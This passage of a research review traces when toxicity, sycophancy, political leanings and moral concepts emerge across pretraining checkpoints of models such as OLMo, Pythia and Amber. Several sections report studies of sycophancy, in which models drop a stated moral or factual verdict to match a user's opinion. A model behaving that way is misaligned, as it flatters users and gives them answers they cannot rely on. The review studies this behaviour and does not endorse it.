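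Waldis and colleagues used Perspective to score every continuation for general toxicity and for five narrower kinds, such as threats and insults. They report the expected maximum toxicity, which is the average worst-case score, separately for toxic prompts, which score at least 0.5, and for all others. The other prompts are "harmless" only in a loose sense, because a prompt that scores 0.49 counts as one.

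The column headings in the published checkpoint results appear to be in the wrong order. The figures for the finished model match those elsewhere in the paper only if the headings follow a different order, which this table uses:

| Kind of toxicity | Toxic prompts, step 5,000 | Step 100,000 | End | Harmless prompts, step 5,000 | Step 100,000 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General toxicity | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
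| Profanity | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Insult | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Sexually explicit | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Identity attack | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Threat | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

For toxic prompts, about 90% of the rise in the average came before step 100,000. After that, no kind of toxicity changed by more than 0.02. Two evaluations in the paper of the same finished model differ by 0.01 on some kinds, so these later changes mean little. For harmless prompts, no kind changed by more than 0.02 over the whole series of checkpoints.

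The number of tokens each checkpoint was trained on is uncertain. The paper lists 0.35 trillion tokens for step 5,000 and 0.7 trillion for step 100,000, which cannot both be right if every step uses the same number of tokens. Its figure of 2.1 trillion for step 500,000 implies about 4.2 million tokens per step. At that rate, step 5,000 comes after about 21 billion tokens and step 100,000 after about 420 billion, roughly a sixth of the run.

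The rise could have happened anywhere between those two points. Most of the increase in stereotype scores in OLMo 2 and Pythia came within the first 40 billion tokens, and toxicity may have followed a similar course. The series also has no score for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much the model had already learned by step 5,000.

Waldis and colleagues conclude that early pretraining is crucial for toxicity. The timing supports only the narrower claim that two trillion more tokens of similar text did not change the level of toxicity much. Different text might have changed it at any point.

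### Threats, insults and other kinds

After toxic prompts, insults rose by 0.11 between step 5,000 and the end of the run, profanity by 0.10 and identity attacks by 0.09. Sexually explicit text rose by only 0.05 and threats by 0.04. The figure for threats depends on the corrected headings. In the table as printed, threats rise by 0.09 and general toxicity by 0.04.

A model might learn to produce profanity before threats, because a single word can make a text profane while a threat usually depends on the whole sentence. Waldis and colleagues measured this dependence on single words by comparing each prompt's score with the score of its most toxic word. The word tended to score higher than the full prompt for profanity and sexually explicit text, but not for threats and identity attacks.

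The OLMo checkpoints do not follow the expected order. At step 5,000, the scores for threats and sexually explicit text had both reached 92% of their final values, while the profanity score had reached only 82%. The threat scores may be less reliable than the others because the prompts contain little threatening language. The prompts' average threat score is 0.04, compared with 0.19 for general toxicity.

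### Amber and K2

LLM360 released many checkpoints of Amber and K2 Diamond, but its papers on them track properties other than toxicity. For Amber, Liu and colleagues ran four benchmarks on all 360 checkpoints. Three test knowledge and reasoning, and the fourth, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Amber's model card lists one more reasoning test and refers readers to the training logs for complete results.

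Liu and colleagues tracked K2 Diamond on 21 benchmarks over 120 checkpoints. The benchmarks include CrowS-Pairs, but none measures how often the model writes toxic text. The team also asked each checkpoint ten questions to look for hidden bias. One was whether a software engineer can be good without being Asian, and the paper prints the answers from five checkpoints. The answers from checkpoints 42 and 132 reject the premise, those from 57 and 198 include stereotypes about Asian engineers, and the one from 360 rejects the premise again.

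Liu and colleagues describe this as flip-flopping, but one answer per checkpoint isn't enough to distinguish a change in the model from chance in sampling. If the model never changed and gave a stereotyped answer 40% of the time, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that exactly two of five answers were stereotyped. Measuring toxicity has the same problem, which is why the standard test uses many continuations of many prompts.

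### Fluency and imitation of the prompt

The simplest explanation for a rise in toxicity is that the model learns to write coherent text, including insults. This should raise the toxicity rate for every type of prompt until the model can write short abusive sentences reliably. Continuations in these tests are often only about 20 tokens long, so the effect could end early in pretraining.

A model also learns to match the tone of its prompt, which can make the rates for toxic and harmless prompts diverge. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the training text is a swearword. A checkpoint that has learned only word frequencies will swear at that rate after any prompt. It writes 500 tokens per prompt (25 continuations of 20 tokens), so about 5% of prompts will get at least one swearword.

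Now suppose a later checkpoint also uses the context. It produces one swearword per 100 tokens after toxic prompts and one per 50,000 after harmless ones. At least one swearword will follow 99% of the toxic prompts but only 1% of the harmless ones. The two rates have moved in opposite directions, although the training text has not changed.

The OLMo results fit a mixture of greater fluency and closer imitation of the prompt. The average score rose by 0.08 for toxic prompts and by less than 0.01 for harmless ones, whereas greater fluency alone should have raised both. Perhaps fluency pushed the harmless score up while closer imitation pushed it down, but Waldis and colleagues did not test this. For the finished OLMo 7B, they found that the correlation between the toxicity of a prompt and that of its most toxic continuation was 0.22 among toxic prompts and 0.40 among harmless ones. Calculating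 this correlation at each checkpoint would show whether imitation became stronger.

By the end of training, models strongly imitate the toxicity of their prompts. *OPT* (2022), Meta's report on a 175B model, sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts, using nucleus sampling with a 90% cutoff. The toxicity rate rose with the toxicity of the prompt in OPT and in the two models compared with it, Google's PaLM and OpenAI's Davinci.

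A neutral cue can also lower toxicity. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that starting the text with Wikipedia's web address reduced the average toxicity of an ordinary model's output, and reduced it more for a model that had seen such addresses during training. It sampled 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens from each model, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a 90% cutoff, and scored them with Detoxify, a downloadable classifier.

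Waldis and colleagues conclude that models replicate and amplify toxicity more than people do. Across six finished base models, the average score after toxic prompts was 0.61, compared with 0.34 for the original human-written continuations. But this compares the most toxic of 25 model texts with a single human one. If human scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.68, they would also average 0.34, and the most toxic of 25 human texts would average 0.65. In a fair comparison, people could therefore score as more toxic than the models.

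### The share of toxic text in the corpus

The idea that models acquire toxicity from their training text dates to the paper that introduced RealToxicityPrompts. Besides their main test, Gehman and colleagues sampled text from five models without a prompt. For every model, expected maximum toxicity passed 0.5 within 100 samples, and for most it passed 0.9 within 1,000. GPT-1, whose training corpus was especially toxic, reached high scores in fewer samples than the others. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had similar training text and similar results.

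These comparisons were suggestive, but the models also differed in size and design. CTRL, a model that takes a label for the type of text to write, was the least toxic when given a Wikipedia label. It was more toxic when given a label for general web text. This result is at least as much evidence that the model imitates the labeled type of text as it is evidence of a difference in training data.

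*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested the role of the corpus more directly by training versions of one model with different shares of text from the forum 4chan. It found little effect on general ability, so researchers can vary the share of toxic text while holding fluency roughly constant.

*Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) studied a model that looks up passages in its own pretraining corpus as it writes. Its output was more toxic than that of a similar model without the lookup, and the increase was larger for toxic prompts. The retrieved passages had an average toxicity of 0.177, compared with 0.146 for the model's own text and 0.132 for passages from Wikipedia. This suggests that the output's toxicity depends on both the corpus and the prompt, because a toxic prompt leads the model to retrieve more toxic parts of the corpus.

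The share of toxic text in the corpus should affect the level of the curve more than its shape. If 2% of documents are toxic, a model that had learned the corpus perfectly would produce toxic documents 2% of the time with no prompt or sampling cutoff. If the mix stays the same throughout pretraining, the rate should approach that level and then stop changing. Amber would be a good test because Liu and colleagues shuffled its whole corpus before training, so the share of toxic text should be almost the same in each of the 360 chunks.

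Comparisons between finished base models provide less evidence about the effect of the corpus. After toxic prompts, OLMo 7B scored 0.58 for toxicity, while the other five models in Waldis and colleagues' study scored 0.62 or 0.63. Waldis and colleagues attribute OLMo's lower score to its carefully filtered data, but OLMo 2 7B, from the same developer, scored 0.63. Llama 2 also scored 0.63 after training on two trillion tokens, and Llama 3.1 scored 0.62 after more than 15 trillion. More training alone does not seem to raise the score, which is consistent with the plateau in OLMo 7B.

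### Why the curve might level off or fall

The plateau in OLMo 7B, like the one in OLMo 2's stereotype scores, probably began too early for a falling learning rate to have caused it. More likely, the model had already learned to write short toxic passages and trained on much the same mix of text from then on.

Part of the plateau could also come from how toxicity is measured. Expected maximum toxicity depends on the worst of 25 continuations, so it can miss a change in how common toxic continuations are, and it can move when their overall number stays the same. Toxicity probability has the same problem. Suppose an early checkpoint has a 3% chance of writing a toxic continuation after any prompt, so that 53% of prompts get at least one in 25. A later checkpoint has a 30% chance after one prompt in ten and no chance after the rest. It writes just as many toxic continuations, but only 10% of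 prompts now get one. A curve showing only the worst-case score would make this look like a large improvement.

Mid-training could lower toxicity because it replaces much of the ordinary web text with selected material. K2 Diamond's data changed in a comparable way in its second stage, when 40% of the text was mathematics and 30% was code, according to Liu and colleagues. One would expect a model to produce toxic text less often without a prompt after such a change. Its responses to toxic prompts could change less, because it may still be able to continue them in the same tone.

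The OLMo 7B series does not test whether a change of training data affects toxicity, because it has no checkpoints from before and after such a change. The finished OLMo 2 7B did go through mid-training, and its toxicity score of 0.63 shows that using selected data late in training does not guarantee low toxicity. But there is no score from just before mid-training, so we cannot tell whether toxicity rose or fell during it.

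Post-training had a much clearer effect. Waldis and colleagues found that toxicity after toxic prompts fell from 0.58 in the base model to 0.42 in the assistant for OLMo 7B, and from 0.63 to 0.36 for OLMo 2 7B. After harmless prompts, it fell from 0.25 to 0.08 for both. Some of the decrease comes from stock phrases such as "as a helpful assistant", but the assistants were still less toxic than the base models when the team excluded texts with such phrases. Stereotype scores, by contrast, barely changed during post-training in OLMo 2 1B.

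### A test that would separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing the same checkpoints with toxic prompts, harmless prompts and no prompt at all. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Tested in the OLMo 7B series? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing fluency | Rises early | Rises early | Rises early | No, as there is no matching measure of fluency |
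| Closer imitation of the prompt | Little change | Falls | Rises | Only indirectly, through the widening gap |
| Share of toxic text in the corpus | Level depends on the share | Level depends on the share | Level depends on the share | No, as there is only one corpus |
| Cleaner data in mid-training | Falls | Falls | Falls less, or not at all | No |

Some of the prompts should come in pairs that differ by one word, abusive in one prompt and neutral in the other, such as "My brother is an idiot who" and "My brother is an engineer who". If imitation of the prompt is growing, the difference in toxicity between the paired continuations will widen even after measures of fluency have levelled off.

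The ten 410M Pythia runs are the best place to start, because they have many checkpoints from the period the OLMo series misses and would show how much the curve varies with the random seed. For each checkpoint, researchers should report both the toxic fraction and the worst-case score, and should sample with and without a cutoff. Because Perspective is closing, they would need a classifier they can run themselves. Human raters should also score some of the text from the earliest checkpoints.

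The computation would be modest, since 22,000 prompts with 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt come to 11 million generated tokens per checkpoint. Waldis and colleagues found that storing OLMo 7B's weights at four-bit precision, which needs much less memory, changed its toxicity scores by no more than 0.01.

Researchers could study the effect of a change in training data with CrystalCoder, another LLM360 model, which has 143 checkpoints. Liu and colleagues trained it in three stages, and about 90% of the text in the last stage was code. K2 Diamond has 20 checkpoints from its second stage, but its learning rate and the length of its training passages changed at the same time as the data. Researchers would find it hard to attribute a fall in toxicity to the new data unless they also continued training on the old mix with the new settings.

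## When do moral, political and other value tendencies form?

Several base models lean politically left, or go along with a user's stated opinion, before any post-training. Few studies have followed such tendencies through pretraining. The best time course is for sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to suit the user without new evidence. It rose sharply in the 7B OLMo 3 at the start of mid-training. Studies of political leaning have tested finished base models, so they can't show when in pretraining the leaning formed.

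### What counts as a stance

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) defines a stance as consistent support for or opposition to a policy, because a base model's answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

They tested for consistency using 239 statements from seven European countries' voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. Each statement has six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combined each version with 12 prompt instructions and sampled 30 answers to each of the 72 resulting prompts, which gives 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on an issue is the average over the relevant statements, from −1 (always opposes) to 1 (always supports).

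A score near zero can mean either that the model's answers change with the wording or that it consistently supports half of the statements on an issue and opposes the other half.

### Sycophancy in 741 checkpoints

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the path from one base model to one released model. Of these, 504 come from pretraining, and 63 are on the path to the 7B OLMo 3 base model.

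Huang and Cai's main test uses 240 short first-person accounts from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral judgments. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai write the assistant's first verdict themselves and run every account with each verdict, so all checkpoints start from the same answers. The user then replies, and the model gives a second verdict, which they read from the probabilities it assigns to "wrong" and "acceptable".

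The user's reply is an opinion ("I'm fairly confident this was acceptable"), a bare challenge ("Are you sure?") or a neutral remark. The neutral remark matters because weak models drop the planted verdict even without pressure. At the end of its first pretraining stage, the 7B OLMo 3 did so 46% of the time. Two measures follow:

- Deference is half the difference in the probability of "wrong" between a user who says "wrong" and one who says "acceptable", averaged over both planted verdicts. Its maximum is 0.5.
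- Capitulation is how often the model abandons the planted verdict under pressure, minus how often it does so after the neutral remark.

Suppose a checkpoint with "wrong" planted gives "wrong" a probability of 90% when the user says "wrong" and 30% when the user says "acceptable". With "acceptable" planted, these probabilities are 70% and 10%. Both differences are 60 points, so deference is 0.30. The model abandons its verdict 70% of the time when the user disagrees. If it does so 40% of the time after the neutral remark, capitulation is also 0.30.

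The results for the 7B OLMo 3 were:

| Measure | End of first pretraining stage | Mid-training, step 2,000 | Finished base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference after a planted verdict | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Deference with no earlier verdict | 0.33–0.34 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.42 |
| Capitulation to an opposing opinion | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

Those 2,000 steps cover about 4.2 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the model's base training. Capitulation to a bare challenge rose slightly later, from −0.03 at step 2,000 to 0.17 at step 4,000.

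The model already followed the user's opinion before mid-training. When a single message contained both the account and the user's opinion, switching the opinion changed the probability of "wrong" by about 67 points. Mid-training seems to have extended this behavior to conversations in which the assistant had already answered.

The rate at which the model abandoned its verdict rose from about 70% to 91% after an opposing opinion, but fell from 46% to about 32% after a neutral remark. So about two-fifths of the jump in capitulation, measured as the difference between these rates, came from the model getting better at keeping its verdict when nobody objected.

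Huang and Cai link the jump to the instruction data added in mid-training, but note that they cannot isolate a cause because several features of training change together. The jump appears only when the prompt marks the speakers with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. With the released model's chat format, the early checkpoints fail a basic comprehension check.

Other families developed differently. K2-Horizon 3.7B deferred and capitulated at its first measured checkpoint, with no lasting trend over 53 pretraining and mid-training checkpoints. In Apertus 8B, capitulation to an opposing opinion stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining, although the pretraining text included instruction-style material. It rose from 0.10 to 0.27 when the developers trained the base model on example answers. Instruction text in pretraining is therefore not enough to produce a jump like OLMo 3's. Across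 29 lineages, the median absolute change in capitulation from base model to release was 0.11.

Sycophancy is not limited to moral questions. On 240 true and false factual claims, the 7B OLMo 3 base model's capitulation was 0.39.

### Which questions a model gives way on

An average can stay high even when the questions that produce it change. Huang and Cai tested how well each checkpoint's pattern across the 240 accounts predicted the released model's pattern, beyond what its unpressured answers predicted. A score of 0 means the checkpoint's pattern adds no predictive power, and 1 means it predicts the released model's pattern perfectly.

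In the three lineages described in most detail, the score never passed 0.15 during pretraining. For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, it reached 0.53 after training on example answers and 0.92 after preference training. For the Think version, it was 0.89 and 0.91 after the same two stages.

On the peanut account, an opposing opinion raised the chance of abandoning the planted verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own assistant, although both were built on the same Llama 3.1 8B base model. In most of these models, then, a general readiness to give way appears before post-training, while the questions on which the finished assistant gives way are mostly settled during post-training. The uncertainty estimates cover variation between accounts, not between training runs, so they don't show how much the timing would vary with the seed.

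### Why studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included someone's claim about the answer, every base model shifted towards that claim, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when the user merely objected to an answer the model had already given, base models largely kept their answer. Every post-trained model dropped its answer more often than its base model did.

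This seems to conflict with the capitulation that Huang and Cai found in base models. But Yao and colleagues looked at correct answers that the models had chosen themselves, and a model should be more likely to keep an answer to which it assigns a high probability than one that a researcher wrote for it. They also tested OLMo 2, not OLMo 3.

Simply counting changed answers can also mislead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, a ratio of 3 to 1. If a user's suggestion makes the wrong answer four times as likely relative to the right one, the model changes its answer. A post-trained model that starts at 90% and 3%, or 30 to 1, keeps its answer under the same suggestion. The suggestion influenced both models equally, but the second started out firmer. Yao and colleagues therefore measure influence and firmness separately.

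The prompt format can also make post-training look like the origin of a tendency that the base model had little chance to show. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that base models rarely answer correctly in a chat format, so they have few correct answers to give up. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) places the origin largely in post-training, based on the models' internal activations, but for four of its five model families it compares only the base model with the released assistant.

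The earliest date comes from *Learning to be fooled* (2026), which studied 25 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. According to Huang and Cai, a suggested answer in the prompt began to sway the model within a few billion tokens. The model may thus learn to follow suggestions early, along with other ways of using the context, while giving way in a conversation comes later.

### Moral concepts and moral verdicts

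Probes could distinguish moral from neutral sentences very early in OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trained probes on 37 checkpoints from steps 0 to 36,000, using 240 sentence pairs. The pairs cover the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Probes for all six reached 100% accuracy by step 3,000, or about 6.3 billion tokens.

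Each accuracy figure comes from only 16 test examples and one seed. A perfect score on 16 examples is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%, so the results can't show which moral category the model learned first.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used the same checkpoints to measure how similar the internal directions for the six categories were. The arrangement of these directions took shape by steps 2,000 to 5,000 and then changed slowly. An earlier version of the analysis showed spikes at every 5,000th step, but these disappeared when the researchers fixed the probes' random seed.

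These probes show when a model learns to recognize that a sentence concerns loyalty, but not when it starts to favour loyalty over fairness. Comparisons of finished models are also limited to moral knowledge. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar structure in all seven base models it tested, which shows that post-training did not introduce it.

Huang and Cai also provide the closest thing to a time course of moral judgment. They recorded the 7B OLMo 3's own verdicts on the moral accounts, with no planted answer, and found that these could change sharply during pretraining. At all 60 checkpoints in a related analysis, the user's stated opinion influenced the second verdict more than the model's own verdict did. In the two released 32B models, the model's own verdict had more influence. The smaller model's moral verdicts therefore reflect the rest of the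 prompt more than a settled value.

A model's judgments may also differ from its choices. According to *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), the OLMo 3 base model chose wrongful actions more readily than its moral judgments would suggest. Later training barely changed the part of this gap caused by pressure, but this pattern did not hold across all model families.

### The political content of training text

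Ceron and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the OLMo 3 pretraining text, and 200,000 from each of the other large collections. They left out code, mathematics and text in other languages. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties.

| Text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
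| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile, deduplicated | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3 post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3 post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The classifier probably understates the skew toward left-leaning text, because it identified only 59% of the left-leaning articles in a set of news articles labelled by people, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones. A separate count based on the leanings of news outlets also showed more left-leaning than right-leaning text in the three web collections.

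Ceron and colleagues classified documents by whether they supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules, and correlated these scores with the models' stances. The correlation was 0.92 between Dolma 3 and the OLMo 3 base model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.99. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia 12B, whose confidence interval included zero. Pythia had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues, and the other two base models lacked one on two issues.

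Each correlation uses only eight data points. The four pretraining collections also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so OLMo 3's stances would probably correlate almost as strongly with text it was never trained on. Ceron and colleagues rightly call the link an association, not proof of a cause.

In OLMo 3, the leaning came before post-training, since the base model leaned in the same direction as its later versions, though usually less strongly. But that base model had already gone through pretraining, mid-training and a long-document stage, so its leaning could have formed in the first few billion tokens, grown throughout, or jumped in mid-training as sycophancy did. Testing one checkpoint with the same prompts would take about 516,000 short answers.

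Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) provide earlier evidence for a causal effect in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six collections of news or Reddit posts, each left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist. They then scored the models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test with social and economic scales from −10 to 10.

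Further training on left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. Social media text changed the score by an average of 1.60 points, and news text by 0.64. Training on more partisan text or for longer did not move the model to the extremes. The experiment shows that text can shift a leaning in an already trained model, but it cannot show when the original leaning formed.

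### Do questionnaires measure anything stable in a base model?

In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found little political leaning before post-training. They gave policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of US voters, to base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the resulting scale for 2022, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about 4.2.

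The base models scored near the centre in both survey years, except Llama, which scored −1.73 in 2022. The tuned versions clustered around −2.75 that year. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the partisan leaning or greatly strengthens it.

A central score can come from a mixture of strong positions, and these base models did give a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. Their most common answers stayed the same more than 85% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so the mixture was not just noise. The researchers excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first option.

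But questionnaires may miss a weak leaning. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found no average skew in base models but warned that their answers were often incoherent. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) again found base models near the centre on three political tests, but it also found that base models leaned mildly left in their vocabulary, policy recommendations and tone towards public figures. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers may explain the difference.

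Wording still affects a model's answers after its language ability improves. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) asked checkpoints about their own inner states in five framings and counted denials. In an OLMo model, denial rates differed by 0.4 points between framings before training, when the output was random. From the first billion tokens onwards, they differed by 32 to 50 points, and the gap was still 43 points after four trillion tokens. Pythia 410M finished training with a gap of 45 points.

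Averaging over many rewordings, including reversed statements, can therefore show which way a base model leans, as it did for OLMo 3. The size of the score is much less reliable, and a score near the centre is poor evidence that the training text had no effect. Aldahoul and colleagues' results still show that post-training can make a weak or mixed leaning much more consistent.

### How quickly post-training changes stances

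In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances at closely spaced checkpoints during post-training. They sampled five answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. They measured how far each probability moved and what share of the training steps it took to get close to its highest or lowest value.

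Training a 3B Llama 3 base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only one point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

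Preference training usually changed a model's values less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely realigns them. Exceptions included a 27-point rise in support on climate change with one algorithm, SimPO. The preferred and rejected answers in the standard preference data mostly expressed similar values, so the data provided little signal for a shift.

Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study. But *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that differences between base models persist after later training in reward models, which developers build from base models to score an assistant's answers.

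## Do internal representations and outward behaviour change together?

Internal representations and outward behaviour change together only loosely, and few studies have measured both in the same checkpoints. Early in pretraining, researchers can often tell from a model's activations whether a word is female or a text is toxic. But this distinction may come from simple word cues, or the model may not use it when generating text.

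### Reading a distinction and using it

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer gives every token an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input. A probe predicts a property of the text from these numbers, usually with the formula

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the activation and p is the probability that the text has the property. Computing w · h means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples without changing the model, then test the probe on examples they held back.

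A steering vector uses the same activations to change the output:

v = average h for texts with the property − average h for texts without it

While the model generates text, researchers replace h with h + αv at a chosen layer. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the output away from the property.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for toxic sentences and (1, 1) for harmless ones. A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 gives the average toxic sentence a 73% probability of being toxic and the average harmless one 27%. But if the later layers set the probability of a swearword from the second number alone, the difference between the averages, (2, 0), has no effect on that probability, and neither does adding it as a steering vector. If those layers begin to use the first number later in training, the output will change while the probe's accuracy stays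 the same.

### Gender in a small Wikipedia model

In *The Birth of Bias*, Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) tracked gender from the first batches of training. They trained an LSTM on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. An LSTM is an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. They ran the training three times with different random seeds, going through the text 40 times in each run.

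Inside the model, the team studied the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before context is taken into account. A probe separated male from female words, such as "son" and "daughter", with about 85% accuracy after the first pass through the training text and 93% after the third.

The way the embeddings stored gender changed more than these figures suggest. About 30% of the way through the first pass, one number in each embedding became the main marker of gender. Used alone, this "gender unit" predicted gender no better than chance at first, but it reached about 90% accuracy after four passes. Meanwhile, a probe that used all the other numbers got worse. The unit mostly marked female words, while information about male words stayed spread across the other numbers.

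For 54 occupations, the team then measured how far the embedding x leaned towards the male or female side:

bias = g · x

where g is the direction that best separates male from female words. To measure behaviour, they took sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" and tested whether the model treated them as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. They calculated this similarity from the model's final internal states, so it reflects a late stage of processing, not text that the model wrote.

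Van der Wal's 2026 thesis gives revised figures. The average bias in the embeddings grew fastest in the first half of the first pass and levelled off only in the last 20 passes. The average bias in sentence similarity rose within the first few batches and then stayed near 0.01 for the last 39 passes, whereas the 2022 paper put that level at about 0.3. A difference of 0.01 is small because similarity ranges from −1 to 1.

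The two averages rose together early on and then separated, but across individual occupations the two measures became more closely correlated. The correlation was only 0.09 about 30% of the way through the first pass, compared with 0.53 at the end of that pass and 0.48 at the end of training. While the averages were rising together, occupations with more biased embeddings were hardly more likely to have more biased sentences, so the early agreement between the averages is weak evidence that one bias caused the other.

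A removal test provides better evidence. Van der Wal and colleagues deleted the part of every embedding that lay along the gender direction, then repeated this for any gender direction that remained. This reduced the bias in sentence similarity, so the later stages of the model used the information. Three rounds hardly affected the model's ability to predict text, but further rounds harmed it. Removal worked much better at the end of training than after the first pass through the training data, probably because gender information had become more concentrated.

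Even so, the two measures changed differently. In the embeddings, one round of removing gender information reduced the female bias and increased the male bias, while in the sentences it mainly reduced the male bias. The team has no satisfying explanation for the difference. Van der Wal's thesis reports that the concentration of gender and the effect of removing it also appear in transformers, the design used by all the newer models discussed here.

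### How much of an early probe result comes from words?

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest set of checkpoint probes in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, covering all 32 layers of all 360 Amber checkpoints. They probed for five distinctions, including those between true and false answers, toxic and harmless statements, and stereotyped and other sentences. Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that models can already distinguish these concepts early in pretraining.

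A probe could reach the same accuracy by detecting individual words. Even an untrained model gives each word its own random list of numbers, so its activations reflect which words are in the text. In a 2026 report on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace showed how much this matters. They studied 39 checkpoints of the 7B OLMo 3, from random weights to the finished assistant, and seven kinds of harmful request, such as those involving violence or privacy violations. For each kind, they subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

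The AUROC of each of these directions is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On new prompts from the same datasets, some directions had an AUROC of around 0.9 near the start of training, before the model could have learned what harm is.

When Maruyama and Pace reworded the test prompts but kept their meanings, some early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, though the scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. In another test, each harmful prompt had a harmless counterpart with the same sentence structure. The untrained model scored close to 0.5, and the scores rose during training. When the harmless counterparts also had different phrasing, the early scores went up again. So the direction can reflect sentence form as well as vocabulary.

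Qian and colleagues give no untrained baseline for their main probe results, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy came from training. They did restart training from random weights to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another, and they describe the information that the activations held about the labels as near zero before training. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not replace running the same probe on the untrained model.

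Word cues do not explain everything. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* compares two sets of moral sentence pairs in early checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. In the first set, one loaded word is enough to tell the sentences apart, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In the second, the moral meaning depends on the combination of words, as when someone lies to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother.

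| | Loaded word | Meaning from context |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a classifier that sees only which words appear | 86% | 63% |
| First checkpoint with average probe accuracy of 70% | Step 1,000 | Step 5,000 |
| Average probe accuracy at step 36,000 | 96% | 77% |

A stricter test trained the probe on three kinds of context-dependent sentence and tested it on a fourth, which shared almost none of the deciding words with the other three. The probe's accuracy rose from 55% in the untrained model to about 82% by step 9,000, or 19 billion tokens. A word-only classifier reached about 60%. The model had therefore learned something about moral meaning in context, but more slowly than the first probe's results suggest.

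### Change after probe accuracy levels off

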